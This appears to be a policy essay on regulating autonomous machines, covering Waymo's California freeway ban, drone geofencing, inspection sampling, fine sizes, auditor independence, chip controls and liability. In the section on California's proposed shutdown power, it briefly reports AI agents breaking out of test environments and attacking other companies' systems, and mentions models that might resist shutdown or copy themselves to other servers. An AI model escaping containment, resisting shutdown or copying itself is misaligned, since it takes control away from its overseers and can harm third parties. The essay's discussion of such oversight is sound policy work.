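On 11 November California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. It called them an "imminent hazard", one of several grounds on which its rules let it restrict a permit immediately. The DMV said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and corrective action, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order covered Waymo's permits to carry the public and to test without a driver. Waymo could ask for a hearing, which the DMV would have to hold within 21 days, but the order would stay in force meanwhile.

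The cars could still do most of their work. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 of them kept running on surface streets in Los Angeles alone. Waymo also kept testing on freeways with trained staff at the wheel. Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that the company stopped freeway rides in its other markets the same day, although California had no power to require this.

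To return, Waymo must convince the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. On 19 November it filed a new recall of 4,488 vehicles over how they handle closed lanes. By the end of the month, its only remedy was to keep them off freeways.

The case shows a practical way to limit a system's reach through its licence. The DMV removed one type of road from the permit and left the rest alone, so it could act without first proving that the whole service was unsafe. It acted fairly quickly, five days after the encounter with the highway patrol, though three cars entered closed lanes in that time.

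Some of this would be hard to repeat in a factory. Waymo's mistakes happened on public roads in front of police and people with phones, while a robot that enters the wrong aisle of a warehouse may have no outside witness. Waymo also owns its whole fleet and can change every car's route remotely, whereas an order to a thousand plant owners would require each of them to act.

The DMV has not set a numerical test for the cars' return. By the 3/n rule, the cars would have to handle about 3,000 closures without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that they mishandle fewer than one in 1,000. They could handle many of these with staff at the wheel, as long as the staff let the software attempt each closure and count every time they have to take over.

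### Virtual fences for drones

Geofencing is a similar limit in software. The machine compares its satellite-navigation position with a map of forbidden areas and stays out of them. DJI, the Chinese company that makes most of the world's consumer drones, began building such fences into its products in 2013. A drone near a major airport would not take off unless its owner had asked DJI to unlock it.

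In January 2025 DJI removed most of these blocks in the United States. Its flight app now shows the aviation authority's restricted areas and warns the pilot, who can dismiss the warning and fly. DJI argued that the law makes the pilot responsible, that no American rule required the blocks, and that they had delayed emergency crews with good reason to fly. It also pointed out that most drones must now broadcast their identity and position. The broadcast helps police find a pilot after an offence, but it cannot keep the drone out of an aircraft's path.

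DJI could drop the blocks because it had adopted them voluntarily, but Waymo needs the DMV's agreement before its cars return to California's freeways. California also requires geofencing for driverless cars in emergencies. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules that let fire and police officials draw a temporary zone around an incident and give the company two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it.

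A factory owner could use the same method to clear robots from a building with a gas leak. It works if the robots' operator receives the message and obeys it. Like RAND's keep-out signals, it may not stop a robot that has been hijacked or is receiving false position data, so locking doors are still useful.

### How many sites to inspect

A permit describes a machine as it was on the day of approval. An inspector can later compare the installed software's checksum with the one on the permit, trip the interlock, and test whether the controller rejects a command outside the permitted range.

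Random visits can show how common violations are. If 1% of sites break the rule, the chance that n random visits find no violators is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to 5% at n = 299. About 300 visits therefore have a 95% chance of finding at least one violator. If they find none, the regulator can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of sites are breaking the rule.

The calculation assumes that inspectors always recognise a violation. If they recognise only half, only 0.5% of visits would reveal one, so they would need about 600 visits. Software violations are easy to miss because an owner can reinstall the approved version just before an announced visit.

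Finding one violator is also much easier than finding them all. If 1% of the 1,465 chemical sites in the earlier cost comparison were breaking the restriction, there would be about 15 violators. Visiting 300 sites would catch about three of them and leave 12 running. If only one site in the country were doing something catastrophic, 300 visits would have about a 20% chance of finding it.

Inspectors can find violators with fewer visits by following evidence, such as tips from workers or suppliers. If one in a hundred sites breaks the rules and one in ten tips leads to a real violation, 30 visits based on tips will find as many violators as 300 random ones. Some visits should still be random, because owners may learn what attracts inspectors' attention and avoid it.

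### Reports of near misses

Incident reports can help inspectors choose which sites to visit, provided the law requires the relevant incidents to be reported. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest AI models, requires developers to report critical safety incidents. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the threshold as high, covering only deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. A rule for cars with the same threshold would not have required Waymo to report any of its 11 closed-lane incidents that autumn.

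California's newer rules for driverless cars also require companies to report system failures, hard braking and cars that get stuck. In a factory, the equivalent would be reporting every time an interlock stops a learned controller or the controller's own limits reject a dangerous command.

Incidents also need to be reported quickly. SB 53 allows 15 days for most reports. Under that deadline, a report on the Burlingame incident could have arrived on 20 November, nine days after the DMV's order. A panel advising Governor Gavin Newsom wants to cut the limit to 48 hours, and Al Bayan reports that the panel would allow only 24 hours for an imminent catastrophic risk.

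Owners have a reason to keep quiet if each report leads to a fine. To avoid this problem, American aviation regulators have since the 1970s waived penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes. A factory rule could do the same for near misses and reserve its heaviest penalties for concealment.

### What a fine has to cost

An owner who thinks only about money will break a rule if the gain exceeds the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. If F is the fine, p the chance of detection and G the gain, the fine deters only when

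F × p > G

In the earlier chemical plant example, an owner would save $200,000 a year by skipping the safeguards a permit requires, or $800,000 a year by running a learned controller despite a ban. If inspectors visit 300 of the 1,465 sites each year, they have about a 20% chance of catching a given violator that year.

| Chance of detection in a year | Fine needed against a $200,000 gain | Fine needed against an $800,000 gain |
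|---|---|---|
| 5% | $4 million | $16 million |
| 20% | $1 million | $4 million |
| 50% | $400,000 | $1.6 million |

These amounts are higher than many laws allow. SB 53 has a maximum of $1 million per violation, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. If a factory rule had the same maximum, the regulator would have to catch more than 80% of violators each year to deter those who stand to gain $800,000. Counting each day as a separate violation would solve this, as would taking back the whole gain in addition to imposing a fine.

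Losing a permit can cost a company much more than a fine. In October 2023, another driver knocked a woman into the path of a driverless car in San Francisco run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The Cruise car hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, saying among other things that the company had misrepresented safety information. Federal and state penalties later came to about $2.1 million. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, and it gave up on robotaxis at the end of 2024. The suspension was not the only reason, but the fines alone would hardly have affected General Motors.

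The threat of suspension is weaker when the permit covers only a small part of the business. A plant that loses permission for one learned controller can go back to manual control and lose $800,000 a year in savings. An owner who expects nothing worse has little to lose by violating the restriction, so fines are still needed.

### California's proposed shutdown power

California's DMV can order cars off a road, but no state agency can yet order an AI company to shut down a model. Governor Newsom asked for proposals on this in September 2026, after AI agents had broken out of test environments and attacked other companies' systems. Two years earlier, he had vetoed a bill that would have required developers to build in a way to shut down their models.

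The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, appeared in mid-November. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* describes how a shutdown order would work. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. The order would take effect at once, though the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, withdraw the order once the danger passed, and investigate afterwards.

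The developer would have to act first, and the state would step in only if the developer failed or refused. Developers would therefore need a tested plan for halting training, disabling agents and cutting off access, agreed with the cloud companies that host their models. Independent testers would check that a model could not resist shutdown or copy itself to another server. The panel also wants power to limit the use of AI to design its successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

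None of this is law. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026, and Al Bayan reports that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, intends to work with them. A proposed ballot measure would create a state commission that could issue emergency orders and certify AI companies every year, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office.

The proposals target large AI developers, so a valve controller trained by an automation company would probably fall outside them. They could still affect factories that rent a large model. If a model directs forklifts in 500 warehouses and the state shuts it down, some forklifts will be carrying a pallet at head height. Each forklift therefore needs to be able to lower its load and stop without the model. The least restrictive order might disconnect the model from the forklifts but let it keep answering questions, which requires the developer to have built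 a separate switch for each use.

### Who pays the auditor

Regulators rarely have enough experts to examine AI models themselves, so several plans rely on outside auditors. One such plan is part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Reuters reported in December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start before anyone has settled what they should check against.

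California is further ahead, at least in legislation. In September Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of auditors and standards for their independence. Neither law requires companies to use an auditor. The November proposals would require it, and would let the state license auditors and revoke the licences of those who lacked skill or independence.

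When a company chooses and pays its own auditor, the auditor may not be independent. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told state senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. The panel suggests that officials could assign the auditors instead.

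Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan found good evidence for this in an experiment on industrial plants in Gujarat, India, published in 2013. Plants normally hired their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the plants then cut their pollution. A learned controller would be harder to measure than chimney smoke, but the auditor's incentives would be much the same.

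An audit of a model also does not cover the plant where the model is used. An auditor in San Francisco may establish that a model usually refuses dangerous requests without learning that a factory in Ohio has connected it to an unguarded press, so somebody still has to inspect the press.

### Chips that enforce rules

Hardware might enforce some rules between visits. *Secure, Governable Chips*, a 2024 report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers for the Center for a New American Security, proposes building protected circuits into advanced AI chips to verify how and where people use the chips. In one version, each chip would need a digital licence that expired unless a regulator renewed it. Without a valid licence, the chip would run slowly or not at all.

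Location checks are closest to use. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of six milliseconds or less means the chip is no more than 600 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer unless somebody has stolen its secret key. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require such checks on advanced chips that American companies export. In December 2025, Nvidia said it had built optional software that could do something similar. Expiring licences are still a research proposal.

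Nvidia opposes compulsory off switches, arguing that they would give hackers a way to disable vital computers. The objection is reasonable, since one stolen signing key could stop every chip that accepted it, the class break described earlier. The designs also suit large data centres better than factories, because a learned valve controller can run on a cheap processor that nobody would think of licensing.

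A simpler mechanism would enforce much of the restriction on a robot. Many processors can already refuse to start any program that lacks an approved digital signature. A robot's motor controller could use this feature to run only the software version named on its permit. The manufacturer should not hold the only signing key, because it could then approve its own changes. Requiring a second signature from the assessor would prevent this, but it would also delay urgent software repairs.

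### Models, imports and updates that escape the rule

Models that anyone can download are the hardest to recall. A government can order a company to switch off a model on the company's own servers, but it cannot reach copies on thousands of private computers. California's report acknowledges this problem, according to Al Bayan. A rule on machines avoids part of the problem, because a chlorine plant has a fixed address, a register entry and a valve with an interlock, whichever model its owner downloads. The rule would do little about a hobbyist who puts the same model into a small robot at home.

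Imported robots may have fewer limits than local law requires. Customs officers cannot test each one, but a government can refuse to approve the model for sale. In December 2025 the US Federal Communications Commission used its control over radio equipment to stop approving new models of foreign-made drones. Drones it had already approved could stay in use. A similar rule for robots would not affect those already in use, and it would raise prices for buyers with no good domestic alternative.

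Remote updates can invalidate a robot's approval after it arrives. Waymo's fix in June reached all of its driverless cars within two weeks, and an update that removed a speed limit could spread just as fast. Even an update intended to improve safety may fail. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that federal investigators are examining whether software sent out in late 2025 failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing school buses with flashing lights. Most of the violations came after the company said it had deployed the remedy. Regulators should therefore ask for test results as well as the installation date. The most important limits should be built into parts that no update can change, such as a smaller motor.

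Random inspections of registered sites cannot find a secret, unregistered one. A large secret robot factory would still use a lot of electricity, receive regular deliveries and employ people who might talk. California's panel would extend legal protection for whistleblowers to contractors and former employees, such as an electrician who had worked at the factory for a month. A single converted machine in an ordinary workshop would leave far fewer signs.

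The rule does not apply in other countries, so a firm may try to avoid it by moving its factory abroad or by directing robots at home from a server abroad. The foreign server is easier to deal with, because local inspectors can still reach the robots and their owner. If the factory moves, the government can ban imports from uninspected plants, but this works only if the country is a big enough market.

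### Liability, insurance and mutual inspection

Liability covers cases that inspectors miss, because anyone harmed can sue. It also covers dangers that no rule addresses. Its weakness, as in the chemical plant comparison, is that the defendant may go bankrupt before paying in full. California requires driverless-car companies to prove they can pay court judgments of up to $5 million, using insurance, a bond or their own funds. That would cover many road crashes but almost none of a $10 billion chemical disaster.

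Compulsory insurance for the full amount would make the owner pay for the risk in advance. If an insurer puts the chance of a $10 billion disaster at one in 20,000 a year, the expected annual loss is $500,000, and the premium has to be at least that. A safeguard that halves the chance saves $250,000 in premiums. If it costs $200,000, the owner has a reason to buy it even without inspections. But insurers have no long record of learned controllers to help them estimate the chance, so they may charge a very high premium or exclude AI from the policy.

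American reactor owners have faced a similar problem since the 1950s. By law, each reactor site carries about $500 million of private insurance, and all the owners share the cost of a larger accident, up to a total of about $16 billion. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they also set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects each plant with a team that includes engineers from rival plants. A poor rating can raise a plant's insurance bill. The owners accept this because one bad accident could close all their reactors. Robot makers that use the same model have a similar interest in one another's safety. But they compete much harder than electricity companies do, and may not want a rival's engineers in the building.

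Countries have inspected each other's factories too. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk for 13 years, and Soviet inspectors lived beside an American one in Utah. They checked departing vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, so neither side had to trust the other's account of what it was making.

Inspectors at a gate can check a missile much more easily than a robot's software. Two robots that look identical may carry different models, and one can receive a new model after it leaves. An inspector could compare a checksum with an agreed list without reading the program, which would protect trade secrets, but the result would be out of date after the next download. A treaty on robots would therefore work better if it limited things that inspectors can count, such as heavy robots, advanced chips and the factories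 that make them.
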